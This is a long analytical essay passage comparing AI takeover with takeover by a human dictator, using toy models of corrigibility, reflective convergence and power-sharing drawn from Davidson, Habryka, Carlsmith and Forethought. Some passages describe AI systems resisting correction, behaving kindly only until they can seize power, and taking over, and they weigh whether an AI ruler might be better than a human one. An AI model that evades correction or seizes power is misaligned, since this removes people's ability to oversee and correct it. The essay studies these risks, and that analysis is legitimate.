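Some invented numbers show how this can reverse the comparison. Measure the goodness of an agent's values on a scale where humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Let AI values average 1 with a standard deviation of 2, and assume that both follow a bell curve. Suppose that only agents scoring below $-1$ seize power. This cut-off is one standard deviation below the average in both groups, so about 16 per cent of each group falls below it. For a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the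 average of the part that lies more than one standard deviation below the mean is

$$\mu - \sigma\,\frac{\phi(1)}{\Phi(-1)} \approx \mu - 1.525\,\sigma$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ the area under it to the left of a point. The humans who seize power therefore average about $-1.5$, and the AIs $1 - 3.05 = -2.05$. AIs have better values in general, but the AI that takes over is likely to be a worse ruler than the human who does.

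Davidson argues that whether an agent seizes power depends mainly on how much it respects laws, property and other people's freedom, and only partly on what it ultimately wants. An agent that cares only about results has a reason to take over even if we would like those results. For AI, the relevant quality is *corrigibility*, the willingness to let humans correct it or shut it down. An AI takeover would prove that the developers had failed to make their system corrigible, but it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it good values.

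To add the correction to the same model, suppose an agent seizes power if its respect for rules is more than one standard deviation below the average for its kind, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between respect for rules and good final values. The average goodness of those who seize power is then $\mu - 1.525\,\rho\,\sigma$.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Humans who seize power | AIs that seize power |
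|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −2.05 |
| 0.66 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the two qualities always go together, the result is the same as before. If the correlation is below about 0.66 in both groups, the AI is the better ruler on average. The same correction also helps human rulers, because a decent person might take control after his AI convinced him that somebody much worse was about to. We would learn little about his final values from that.

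The correlation may also differ between the two groups. It is probably substantial in humans, since a psychopath tends to lack both respect for rules and concern for others. If $\rho$ is 0.7 for humans and 0.3 for AI, the human average is about $-1.1$ and the AI average about 0.1. But the experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that bad qualities can occur together in AI systems too. If training failures usually spread from one quality to others, Davidson's correction is much weaker, although the spread was uneven in those experiments.

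### Replies on behalf of human rulers

Many readers who discussed *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong rejected the assumption that AI values would be good on average. Several thought everything depends on how hard alignment is, because this affects both how likely an AI is to seize power and how bad its goals are if it does.

For example, suppose we think alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it's easy, the goodness of AI values averages 1 and the chance of an AI takeover is 2 per cent. If it's hard, the average is $-3$ and the chance is 40 per cent. Before any takeover, we would expect an average of $-1$. Once an AI has taken over, the probability that alignment was hard is $0.40/(0.40+0.02)$, or about 95 per cent, and the expected average falls to about $-2.8$. A takeover should thus lower our estimate of every AI's values, including those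 of systems that hadn't rebelled.

Kind behaviour in training might also tell us very little, since a system may cooperate only until it has a chance to take over. One reader compared chat models to an alien who has learned that humans will kill it if it isn't nice. Another objected that if a model plays a kind character in every situation, including ones where it believes it has complete power over someone, then that character is what the model is like. That objection is reasonable for a model people can test, but the test would require fooling the model into thinking it ruled the world, and a superintelligence might be very hard to fool.

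Davidson doubts that AI would care about anything truly alien, because humans and AI systems tend to divide the world into similar concepts. A reader pointed out that networks often learn goals their trainers never intended, and gave the example of a network that was supposed to recognise tumours but learned to recognise the rulers in the pictures. This doesn't quite answer Davidson, since a ruler is a familiar object, but it does show that an AI could have a goal we understand easily and still have no use for us.

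He raises a related worry himself. Future systems will probably spend much of their training on automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward them for getting the job done. They might come to value steady progress and avoid anything not strictly necessary, and a civilisation built on such values could be very efficient but nearly worthless. An AI trained for counselling might turn out kinder than one trained for logistics. He suggests training a software-writing AI in a simulated company, with colleagues and customers, and sometimes rewarding it for how it treats them.

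Even a bad human ruler may have one advantage over an AI, which is that he would probably keep some humans around. Most of what people want beyond food and safety involves other people, whether they want to be loved or feared. Almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, whereas an AI might kill everyone in pursuit of something else. A sceptic replied that dictators have needed other people until now, and that someone like Hitler might kill more than 95 per cent of humanity if he could replace them with AIs he liked better. AI companions will probably become funnier and more attractive than humans eventually, but it is unclear whether a ruler would accept their admiration as a substitute.

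### Replies on behalf of AI rulers

The main point in favour of AI is that it probably wouldn't be cruel for its own sake. Humans hurt each other out of revenge, envy, religious zeal and sexual desire, and often justify it on moral grounds. Causing pain doesn't help achieve most goals, so an AI with strange values would have no particular reason to do it. Davidson treats sadism and revenge as a large part of what makes human takeover dangerous. The point is weaker for AI that picks up villainous characters from human writing, as the models with emergent misalignment seem to have done.

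Davidson also thinks an AI able to seize power would be less likely than a human to make enormous blunders, such as mishandling threats from other powerful agents. He concedes that a human who followed AI advice would do equally well, so the AI has this advantage only over humans who ignore such advice.

He also accepts part of the optimists' argument about secure power. Many people with dark traits behave badly because they gain from it, and a world leader with abundant wealth would have less to gain. A LessWrong reader doubted that anyone's needs are ever fully met. Nobody thought of air conditioning as a necessity two hundred years ago, and a billionaire may now see staff to clean his mansion as one. If each doubling of the general's wealth makes him a little happier, he will always have some reason to take what his subjects have, although that reason weakens as he gets richer.

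Distance may limit the damage a selfish human does. Another reader suggested that a dictator would make life miserable for the people he sees every day and somewhat bad for those within easy reach of his orders, but would have no strong wishes about other galaxies. If he let people settle them freely, most of the universe might turn out well even under a very bad ruler. This fits the limits on communication described earlier. But a ruler who wanted to live as long as physics allows might instead send machines to store up all the energy within reach. Ideology is also dangerous, because a ruler who believes that everybody everywhere must live by his creed has a reason to control even a galaxy a billion light years away, which a man who only wants a palace and a harem lacks.

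## Whether reflection would lead different controllers to the same ends

A ruler who wants to force his creed on a distant galaxy may change his mind, since he has as long as he likes to think and an AI that can answer nearly any question he asks. If every likely controller would come to want the same things after enough thought, it would matter much less who won. The general, his rivals and the board of an AI company might rule very differently for a few centuries but do much the same things after that. In the earlier notation, $p(f)$ would hardly depend on $c$.

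### What idealised reflection means

People often want something only because they are mistaken. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense Fred wants box B. Idealised reflection applies the same idea to a person's whole outlook. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, lists three ways to improve one person's judgement in its entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*: knowing more, considering more arguments, and having better self-knowledge and self-control.

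Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. He called this *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV. The AI should act where people's improved wishes agree and mostly leave things alone where they don't. It would stop anyone from destroying people for raw material, but it wouldn't make personal choices for them, such as what to eat. People now also speak of one person's CEV, meaning the values that person alone would reach, and this is the version that matters for a sole ruler.

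Reflection might lead a cruel ruler to kinder ends if he wishes to be a better person. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but tells himself that Steve is dangerous. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. But this depends on Fred already hoping to change, and a man who was proud of his hatred might keep it after the same reflection.

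The definition leaves open whose wishes to include, among other choices. Arbital's version includes everyone now alive. A reader objected that one could just as well weight people by their present influence, or include everybody who has ever lived. Including everyone doesn't guarantee a kind result. Yudkowsky worried that perhaps only 20 per cent of people would care about niceness after reflection, and that the rest might vote for a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them.

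Somebody must also decide what counts as an improvement. Defining "wiser" by Fred's own standards makes the result depend on what he admires today, while defining it by the programmers' standards builds some of their morality into the procedure. Yudkowsky allowed that different reasonable definitions might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard, or might all lead to the same one. The order of learning could matter too, since a person who hears the case for mercy first may then judge the case for revenge differently.

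Let $v$ stand for a ruler's starting values, $r$ for the way he reflects, including the order in which he learns things, and $T_r(v)$ for the values he ends up with. The claim that controllers converge is then

$$T_r(v) \approx T_{r'}(v')$$

for any two likely controllers, with starting values $v$ and $v'$ and ways of reflecting $r$ and $r'$. Two rulers could end up far apart because they began with different values or because they thought about them differently. A designer could force agreement by extrapolating only what all human minds share and ignoring the rest, but that would no longer tell us what a particular ruler would come to want.

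### Why rulers might converge

Humans have similar bodies, genes and brains, and nearly all grow up among other people. Much of their moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. A superintelligence could tell them who was right. It could also point out mistakes in reasoning they would recognise at once, and find arguments no human has thought of. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that each person could run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years.

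Wealth might bring rulers together as well. Some preferences are *satiable*, which means that further resources soon add little, as with food or palaces. Others are *linear*, so that each further unit of resources is worth as much as the last. Suppose that the general has $W$ units of resources, spends $s$ of them on himself, and uses the rest to help strangers, whom he cares about only faintly. Let his satisfaction be

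$$U = \ln s + \beta\,(W - s)$$

where $\beta$ measures his concern for strangers. He does best by spending $1/\beta$ units on himself, provided he has that many. If $\beta$ is one millionth, he keeps the first million units and gives away everything else. A ruler with a billion units would therefore spend 99.9 per cent of them on other people, although he hardly cares about them.

However, linear preferences need not be kind. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that someone might want ever more shrines to himself, more blissful copies of himself, or galaxies to own like collector's items. If the general has a linear wish for monuments as well as for the good of strangers, he will devote everything beyond his first million units to whichever has the larger $\beta$, even if it is larger by only 1 per cent. The argument implies that a ruler will devote most of his resources to a linear want, but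 not that different rulers will have the same one.

The behaviour of rich people today gives little support to the hopeful version. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate, the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. This is weak evidence about someone who owns a galaxy, since billionaires can still find plenty of things to buy for themselves.

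### The case of Vladimir Putin

Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, tests this optimism on the president of Russia, whom he considers a pretty bad man. He claims that the vast majority of humans, including those we call evil, would after reflection want a world full of flourishing people, though he allows that humans might diverge radically from one another. Putin has friends, probably loves some people and wants his country to prosper. Like the optimists about secure power, Habryka thinks that much of Putin's cruelty helps him stay in office and would stop once he was safe. He expects most animals and AI systems, however, to end up with values very distant from ours.

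Habryka also argues that indifference to suffering would do less harm than people fear. A farmer who only wants meat has no need for a cow that can suffer, since the most efficient way to produce meat is to grow muscle and fat without the rest of the animal. Likewise, a mind designed from scratch to admire a ruler probably wouldn't need to be able to feel pain. A vengeful ruler could torture his existing enemies forever, which Habryka agrees would be pretty bad. But the ruler would have to create vast numbers of new victims before the torture outweighed the good in the rest of the universe, and Habryka thinks very few people would want to do this.

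Readers replied that some people enjoy crushing others for its own sake. A zealot might want sinners in hell because God wants it, then come to see their punishment as part of what makes a world just. If he later stopped believing in God, he could still want them in hell. Habryka answered that such wishes mostly wouldn't grow with a ruler's resources. He put the chance that Putin has a basic liking for torture at about 3 per cent, and said he was at least 90 per cent confident in his overall view of Putin. Both figures are personal guesses from a post he says he wrote quickly.

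If selfish wishes don't grow with resources, a dictator might create little good as well as little cruelty. For example, he might hoard energy to prolong his own life and keep only a small court around him. Habryka replied that most people want children, and want their children to have children, which would fill the cosmos in time. That could happen, but a ruler who means to live forever may see heirs as rivals.

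The most worrying reply describes a ruler who hates one man, Bob. The ruler realises on reflection that letting go of his hatred would end Bob's pain. Since he wants above all for Bob to suffer, he stops reflecting on his hatred so that he won't lose it. Habryka considers this a dysfunctional loop that most people wouldn't endorse, and he may be right about most people. But the loop is coherent, and a ruler in it could stay cruel however intelligent he became, because he would use his intelligence to protect his hatred.

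One participant in the discussion of *many individual cevs are probably quite bad*, a May 2026 reply to Habryka, guessed that about 1 per cent of people have more sadism than empathy even when under no pressure. He put the risk of getting such a ruler at about 10 per cent, because psychopaths seek power. These figures imply a selection effect close to the tenfold one assumed earlier. Nobody in the exchange had data on how such people would reflect.

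### Small differences, large disagreements

Yudkowsky has long argued that value is *fragile*, meaning that a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals could produce a worthless future. If its goals left out the human dislike of boredom, for example, it might replay a single wonderful experience forever. Two agents with different goals can agree about all the ordinary options but disagree about the extreme ones, which a superintelligence can reach. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, asks why this should apply between humans and AI but not between two humans.

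Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endless repetition, or with life inside a machine that simulates experiences. If they still held these views after reflection and controlled the future, they would wreck it by Yudkowsky's standards. Carlsmith also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city and then split. In ordinary life, a utilitarian and a religious believer both give to charity. If they took their views to extremes, the utilitarian would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believer would sing hymns for ever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

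Carlsmith calls the claim that reflection would lead different controllers to the same ends a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". A general who wrongly believes that his tanks can float will lose them and learn that he was wrong. But if he wants monuments more than he wants living people, he will get monuments, and nothing he observes in the physical world will show him that he made a mistake.

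If tiny differences in values were enough to ruin the future, nobody could trust anyone else with it, or even trust their own later self, whose values might have changed. Carlsmith rejects that conclusion and thinks that many humans would do far better than a paperclip maximiser. His argument is mainly a demand for consistency. People who think that tiny differences would ruin the future should fear most human rulers too. If they trust most human rulers, they need to explain why an AI with roughly human values would be so much worse.

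Carlsmith and Habryka therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both allow that people might end up with different values after reflection. The important question is how many of those end points would be good, which depends on $V$ as well as on psychology.

Participants in the May 2026 discussion also disagreed about the order of learning. One argued that order can't matter to someone who takes in everything. For beliefs, probability theory supports him. If $H$ is a hypothesis and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are two pieces of evidence, then

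$$P(H \mid E_1, E_2) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E_1, E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_1, E_2)}$$

and the answer is the same whichever piece comes first. Another participant replied that values can work more like a taste for beer. Most people dislike beer at first and come to enjoy it if they persist, while those who give up don't miss it. Both outcomes are stable, so a person's history decides which one he reaches. He suggested that an all-knowing Hitler might lose every false belief about Jews and still enjoy feeling superior to them. His opponent thought that this pleasure also rests on beliefs and would fade under honest examination. The formula can't settle that dispute, because it says nothing about tastes. Even for beliefs, the result depends on the starting probability $P(H)$.

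### Two rulers and the value of digital minds

Anna and Ben might each gain control of superintelligent AI. They know the same facts, including exactly how digital minds work, and both want as many good lives as possible. A unit of energy can support either one biological person or 1,000 digital people. Anna thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that a digital life matters as much as a biological one, and a 45 per cent chance that it doesn't matter at all. Ben puts these chances at 45 and 55 per cent.

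If Anna and Ben acted on these views straight away, both would fill the universe with digital minds. A unit of energy produces one life's worth of value if it is used for a biological person. If it is used for digital people, it produces an expected 550 by Anna's estimate and 450 by Ben's.

Now suppose that Anna and Ben reflect first. Each considers a woman whose surgeons replace her neurons with chips, one at a time, while she goes on talking as before. Both feel that she still matters, but also that a machine can only imitate a person. These ideas conflict, so each gives up the one that seems weaker to them. Anna decides that the woman matters, and Ben decides that she doesn't. Next they consider a copy of the woman, and then a digital mind that was never human. Both treat like cases alike, so their first decision settles the others. In the end Anna is certain that digital lives count fully,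 and Ben is certain that they count for nothing.

Neither Anna nor Ben has made a factual mistake or contradicted themselves, and they would have agreed about what to do if they had reflected less. Yet Anna would judge that Ben's universe of biological people has 0.1 per cent of the value it could have had, and Ben would judge Anna's universe worthless.

Whether Anna and Ben act differently depends on how certain they become. If Ben had still given even a 1 per cent chance to the idea that digital lives matter, he would have expected 10 lives of value from each unit of energy spent on digital people, against one from the same energy spent on a biological person, and he would have acted as Anna did. Rulers who remain uncertain about their conclusions might therefore act alike even when their opinions differ a lot, at least if they are willing to act on small probabilities.

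### Convergence on the truth

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether there would be *widespread*, *accurate* and *motivational* convergence among people with power, meaning that most of them would reach a nearly correct view of what makes the future good and want to bring it about. MacAskill and Moorhouse were surprised that many readers of their drafts expected this, and that these readers thought even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of ending well. With a single controller, convergence need not be widespread, since only one person has to get it right, but nobody else can make up for that person's mistakes.

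A controller must also want to do good, whatever good turns out to be, to have a reason to follow an argument that condemns his project. Philosophers call this wanting to do good *de dicto*. Suppose Anna wants to help digital people because she thinks it is the best thing to do. She has this motive if she would switch to something else on learning that it was better. If she would carry on regardless, she is attached to one project that she happens to consider good, which philosophers call wanting the good *de re*.

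That people now agree on many moral questions doesn't show that they are close to converging. Nearly everybody values health, but largely because it helps with almost any other aim. Once everyone is healthy and rich, someone who wants the most pleasure and someone who wants to satisfy the most preferences will start building very different worlds. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk from a shared starting point. Two walkers whose headings differ by one degree are 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres, and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. By this analogy, people seem to agree partly because they haven't reflected for long.

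The moral progress of recent centuries is somewhat better evidence, but it may have had causes that a dictator could remove. Groups that suffered discrimination protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens can't do this, and designers could build digital minds that never complain. Even humans might be unable to do it under a ruler who doesn't need their labour and can easily put down a revolt.

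Whether different rulers would converge depends partly on whether there is a moral truth to find. If moral realism is correct, they would all be looking for the same truth, and good reasoning might bring their beliefs together. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that the correct view would strike most people as weird and even alien, so rulers might learn it and not want to follow it. If moral judgements always bring some motivation (internalism), a ruler who likes his life may avoid learning the truth in case it moves him to change, while if they don't (externalism), he may learn it and be unmoved.

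Under anti-realism, the difficulty is agreement rather than motivation. On *subjectivism*, one version of anti-realism, what is good for a person to promote depends on that person's own preferences, perhaps after reflection. He will probably be motivated to promote it because it comes from his own wants. But different people start with different wants and have no correct method of reflection to share.

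| View of morality | Would reflective rulers agree? | Would they act on their conclusions? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism with internalism | More likely | To some extent, unless they avoid learning the truth |
| Realism with externalism | More likely | Only if they happen to care |
| Subjectivism about present preferences | Very unlikely | Yes, since they want these things already |
| Subjectivism about reflective preferences | Unlikely | Probably, if they trust their reflective selves |

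Even two subjectivists who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. There may be a vast number of possible experiences that no human has had. If only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best one, as MacAskill and Moorhouse argue elsewhere, two utilitarians who favour different experiences could each create a future that lacks nearly all the value the other thinks is achievable.

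Their case seems stronger under anti-realism. Under realism, it relies on a guess about how strange the moral truth is, and a truth that looks alien at the start of reflection might look obvious by the end. Realism is also the only one of these views that gives much hope that an AI controller would reach the same ends as humans. If humans converge only because they share a human starting point, it may matter little which human is in control, but putting an AI in control instead may matter a great deal.

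### What an actual ruler would do

The rulers considered so far have been willing to reflect. For reflection to make the general rule well, he has to reflect openly, reach a good conclusion and act on it. If he has an 80 per cent chance of success at each step, he has only about a 51 per cent chance of completing all three. A 90 per cent chance overall would require about 97 per cent at each step. He might also rule well without much reflection, for instance out of ordinary kindness.

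An actor in control of superintelligent AI may never begin to reflect on what is good. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people today would find such reflection senseless, expect it to change nothing, or dislike the person it would turn them into. They imagine a man who is buying his partner a birthday present and suspects that, after countless years of ethical thought, he would no longer put his partner's interests above a stranger's. He will probably buy the present anyway. Knowing that you would change your mind after a million years of thought isn't much of a reason to change it today, and the arguments that would persuade you then may be too hard to follow now. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

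Habryka thinks a long life makes a refusal to reflect unlikely. His example is Putin, who understands the value of intelligence and information and so would presumably use his AI to get more of both. Putin would have to work at staying the same for thousands of years. The example assumes an AI that is both powerful and largely aligned, and Habryka concedes that things would go much more stupidly in most worlds where someone like Putin takes power. One reader added that a ruler can become far cleverer without examining his values. He might ask for better weapons, longer life and a complete theory of physics, and never ask whether he should be in charge.

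A ruler who prefers advisers who agree with him might also reflect only within limits. He could order an AI to reason as deeply as it could, but never to question his religion. Two rulers with such advisers could reflect for a million years and end up disagreeing more than when they began. A religious ruler could even have a superintelligence fabricate evidence for his beliefs by building a convincing god, then erase his memory of ordering it.

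Finally, like the zealot who made himself unable to doubt, he might fix his beliefs before he heard any argument against them. Some participants in the discussion of *many individual cevs are probably quite bad* thought this was obviously foolish and that a good AI adviser would talk him out of it. Another admitted that he too would want some protection against changing for the worse. If his future self wanted to fill the universe with torture chambers, he would like someone to restore his present mind and let it work out what had gone wrong.

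A milder safeguard would let a person try out each change for a while, return to his earlier state, and decide from the record whether to adopt it. Short trials would catch sudden disasters, but he would need long ones to notice thousands of small, individually reasonable steps that together turned him into a psychopath. This seems like sensible caution for a decent person, but it would also let a tyrant's present self veto every improvement. He could see from the record that a kinder version of himself had freed his prisoners, and reject the change.

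## What changes when one actor decides instead of many

If a sole ruler rejects every change that would make him kinder, nobody else has the resources to make up for it. Ten thousand people who shared control could tolerate a few members like him, because the others would still decide what to do with their own shares. But they might threaten each other, race to claim other stars, or fight a war that left one of them in sole control.

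### Who gets the distant galaxies

When many people share power, those with linear preferences can end up with most of space, because those with satiable preferences soon have enough. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, an essay on how many people should share power after an intelligence explosion, uses a hypothetical auction of everything in space to show how this could happen.

Suppose a thousand equally wealthy people bid in the auction. Of these, 990 want a good life in or near the Milky Way, and ten want as many galaxies as they can get. The 990 spend all their money on nearby stars, which drives up the price of those stars, while the ten buy everything else. The ten end up with nearly all of the reachable universe, though they had only 1 per cent of the money. They might fill it with happy people or with shrines to themselves.

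A sole ruler would decide how to use the galaxies himself instead of auctioning them. If his preferences are satiable, so that beyond some point more resources don't matter to him, he may leave the distant galaxies empty, or let other people settle them if he is generous. If his preferences are linear, so that each additional galaxy is worth as much to him as the last, he will use every galaxy for the thing he wants most.

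### Moral trade

In *moral trade*, parties with different moral views make an exchange that leaves each better off by its own view. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two people who care about different kinds of waste. One agrees to start recycling if the other stops dropping litter, and both think the world is better for it.

The gains could be much larger in space. Suppose that a traditionalist and a utilitarian each own half of every galaxy. The traditionalist wants a society of flourishing humans in the Milky Way. This makes up 99 per cent of what she cares about, and the other galaxies make up the rest. The utilitarian values every galaxy equally. If they don't trade, each gets half of what they want. If they trade so that she owns the whole Milky Way and he owns everything else, she gets 99 per cent of what she wants and he gets nearly 100 per cent.

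A weak party can gain even more in proportion. Suppose the utilitarian owns only a thousandth of each galaxy. His share of the Milky Way is worth about 0.1 per cent of everything the traditionalist wants, so she would give up as much as a tenth of the other galaxies to get it. He could end up with a hundred times what he started with.

Sometimes the same resources can serve two parties' goals. One may care only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, but they could agree to create beings who have both. If such a being takes 10 per cent more resources to create than one that is only blissful or only wise, each side gets about 91 per cent of its ideal, instead of the half it would get by splitting the resources evenly.

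Two parties gain much less from trade when both have linear preferences and want very specific things. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two believers who agree that worship matters more than anything else but worship different gods. Neither has anything the other would accept in exchange for a galaxy, and no single temple would satisfy both. Either believer could make a better deal with an environmentalist, even though their views seem further apart.

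People who hope to buy distant resources for a good cause should bargain early, because a person who is still short of ordinary comforts may sell a claim to distant galaxies cheaply. Once she has all the comforts she wants, any further wealth goes to whatever linear wants she has, and she will keep the galaxies to satisfy them.

If the general owns everything, the utilitarian has nothing to trade with him. The general may care no more about distant galaxies than the traditionalist does, and he would lose almost nothing by letting the utilitarian have them, but he would have to give them away. He also can't make up for the lost trade by trading with himself. Two people with one wish each would both keep their own share, but a ruler with both wishes spends everything on the stronger one if he values each in proportion to the resources it gets.

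### How many powerholders would be best

Trade can help a good cause only if someone with power supports it, and a larger group of powerholders is more likely to include such a person. Forethought models this with three types of powerholder. *Bodhisattvas* want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing beings. *Rivals* also want as many galaxies as possible, but for incompatible purposes, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. *Easygoers* have preferences that can be fully satisfied, and they don't care much what happens far away.

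The easygoers buy up the Milky Way and its neighbours, and the bodhisattvas and rivals split the rest. If there are $B$ bodhisattvas and $R$ rivals with equal wealth, the future achieves a share $B/(B+R)$ of the value it could have had. Let $p$ be the fraction of people who are bodhisattvas and $q$ the fraction who are rivals. If $N$ powerholders come from the population at random, the expected share is

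$$\frac{p}{p+q}\Big(1-(1-p-q)^N\Big)$$

The part in large brackets is the chance that the group includes at least one bodhisattva or rival. When it does, each such person is a bodhisattva with probability $p/(p+q)$, so bodhisattvas get that share on average.

Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. The expected share is then 0.01 per cent under a single ruler, about 9 per cent with a thousand powerholders and about 43 per cent with ten thousand. It cannot exceed 50 per cent, because bodhisattvas and rivals are equally common. Beyond about a hundred thousand powerholders, adding more makes the result more predictable but hardly changes the expected share.

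Nobody knows the real rates. Forethought estimates that between 0.1 and 50 per cent of people are committed enough to use most of their resources for good. Of these, 10 to 50 per cent would reflect in the right way, and 1 to 100 per cent of those would start from the right intuitions. Multiplying these ranges gives between one bodhisattva in a million people and one in four. If every order of magnitude in this range is about equally likely, and rivals are roughly as common as bodhisattvas, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders adds about the same expected value, until there are somewhere between 100,000 and a million powerholders.

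The result depends heavily on how common rivals are. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if one person in $N$ has altruistic preferences, so do about ten in every $N$ people with linear preferences of any kind. On that guess, if one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, about one in ten has linear preferences, and nearly all of these are rivals. The ceiling then falls from 50 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and thirty powerholders are enough to get close to it. Rivals could easily be this common if wealth and reflection turn easygoers into people who want more galaxies.

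People who expect most rulers to become good after reflection would choose quite different rates. If half of all people would end up as bodhisattvas and one in ten as rivals, a single ruler would achieve 50 per cent of the possible value on average, and a large group about 83 per cent. Sharing power would still help, but it would no longer make the difference between almost nothing and a good outcome.

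The model also assigns no value to a future in which a kind ruler makes the Milky Way a paradise and leaves the rest of the universe empty. It assumes that value is linear in resources and that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best one. On a view that gives most weight to people nearby, such a ruler could be excellent.

### Deals to fund what everybody values a little

If most powerholders are rivals, they might still agree to pay for something they all care about a little, which Forethought calls a *moral public good*. Let $x_i$ be what person $i$ spends on a private project, $y$ the total that everyone spends on the shared good, and $m$ the value a person places on a unit of the shared good compared with a unit of their own project. Person $i$'s satisfaction is

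$$u_i = x_i + m\,y$$

Suppose that everybody wants monuments to himself and values a unit spent on happy strangers at a fraction $m = 1/1{,}000$ of a unit spent on his monuments. Nobody would spend a unit on happy strangers by himself, because he would lose one unit of monuments and gain the equivalent of only a thousandth. But if 2,000 people each agree to contribute one unit, each loses one and gains the equivalent of two. In a deal among $N$ people, everyone at least breaks even when $N \geq 1/m$, which here requires at least a thousand people.

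Since these preferences are linear, the 2,000 would do best to give up their monuments entirely and spend everything on happy strangers, whereas any one of them ruling alone would spend everything on monuments. This holds even if no one in the group is a better person than the lone ruler. But someone has to enforce the deal, because each person would do better still if the other 1,999 contributed and he didn't.

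Forethought guesses that $m$ lies between one in a million and one, with each order of magnitude equally likely. If so, larger groups make more deals possible, up to about a million people. Forethought doubts that values of $m$ far below one in a million matter much, because people can hardly tell such a weak preference from having none. Some people with so little at stake in the shared good could probably find a better deal within a smaller group.

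Forethought illustrates these smaller deals with ten people from ten nations. Each values national glory at 80 per cent of copies of himself, and *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, at 11 per cent. The ten do best by funding hedonium together, since each gets $10 \times 0.11 = 1.1$ units of satisfaction for each unit he contributes. Forethought claims that twenty people, two from each nation, would prefer to fund national glory in pairs. By its own formula, this is wrong, because a pair gets $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$, while all twenty together get $20 \times 0.11 = 2.2$. A nation's members do better funding national glory on their own only if they make up more than about 14 per cent of the powerholders. A deal among all powerholders could therefore fail even in a very large group, if a few big blocs dominate it.

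### Equals who argue, and people who would destroy everything

Sharing power might also improve how powerholders reflect. A dictator may have only flatterers around him, but a few dozen powerholders with different views can tell each other unwelcome things and are hard to ignore. Forethought thinks most of this benefit comes from going from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred, provided they talk to each other rather than to AIs that agree with them.

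Larger groups are more likely to include someone who will argue for a rare but important idea. If everyone else cares only about conscious experience, one powerholder might use AI labour to make the best case for some other kind of good. Forethought expects adding powerholders to help in this way only up to about 10,000, because a group that large would probably include someone curious enough to have AIs examine every known value system and invent millions of new ones.

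Each new member might also be a *destroyer*, someone who would wreck the universe if he could. He might use up distant resources by spreading through space as fast as possible, or set off vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread outwards at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If $d$ is the fraction of people who are destroyers, and a single one reduces the value of the future to zero, the expected share becomes

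$$\frac{p}{p+q}\Big((1-d)^N-(1-d-p-q)^N\Big)$$

The table again supposes that bodhisattvas and rivals each make up one person in 10,000.

| Powerholders | Expected share, no destroyers | Expected share, one destroyer per million people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 million | 50% | 18% |
| 10 million | 50% | 0.002% |

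With these rates, the best number is about 27,000. Forethought guesses that the destroyer rate is between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million, and averaging over that range gives a best number of about 10,000. Forethought thinks a single person probably couldn't do this much damage, because the other powerholders would see the danger and make him accept restrictions before he left the solar system.

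Combining these considerations, Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is roughly 10,000 to a million. It calls some of the inputs wild guesses and suspects the true figure is higher, since the models leave out fairness and the tendency of coups to put bad people in charge. It concludes that preventing coups by small groups is especially important, more so than preventing looser concentrations of power such as rising wealth inequality.

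Forethought's estimate also assumes that powerholders differ from each other as much as randomly chosen humans do. The staff of an AI company who seized power together would be much more alike. If 10,000 powerholders were made up of groups of a hundred who all thought the same way, they would be about as likely to include someone who pursues the good as a hundred independent people would, and the expected share would be 1 per cent instead of 43.

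### What competition could do to values

The strongest reason to prefer one decision-maker is that competition might otherwise destroy what everybody values. Suppose that some colonies in space spend part of their income on art and leisure, while others spend everything on growth and so grow 0.1 per cent faster each year. If the two kinds start in equal numbers, the colonies without art will outnumber the others by about 22,000 to one after 10,000 years, even if no colony attacks another.

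Bostrom argues that a singleton could prevent this by changing which traits help its members multiply. For example, it could tax the colonies without art until both kinds grew at the same rate. He sees no firm reason to think evolution will always favour what we care about.

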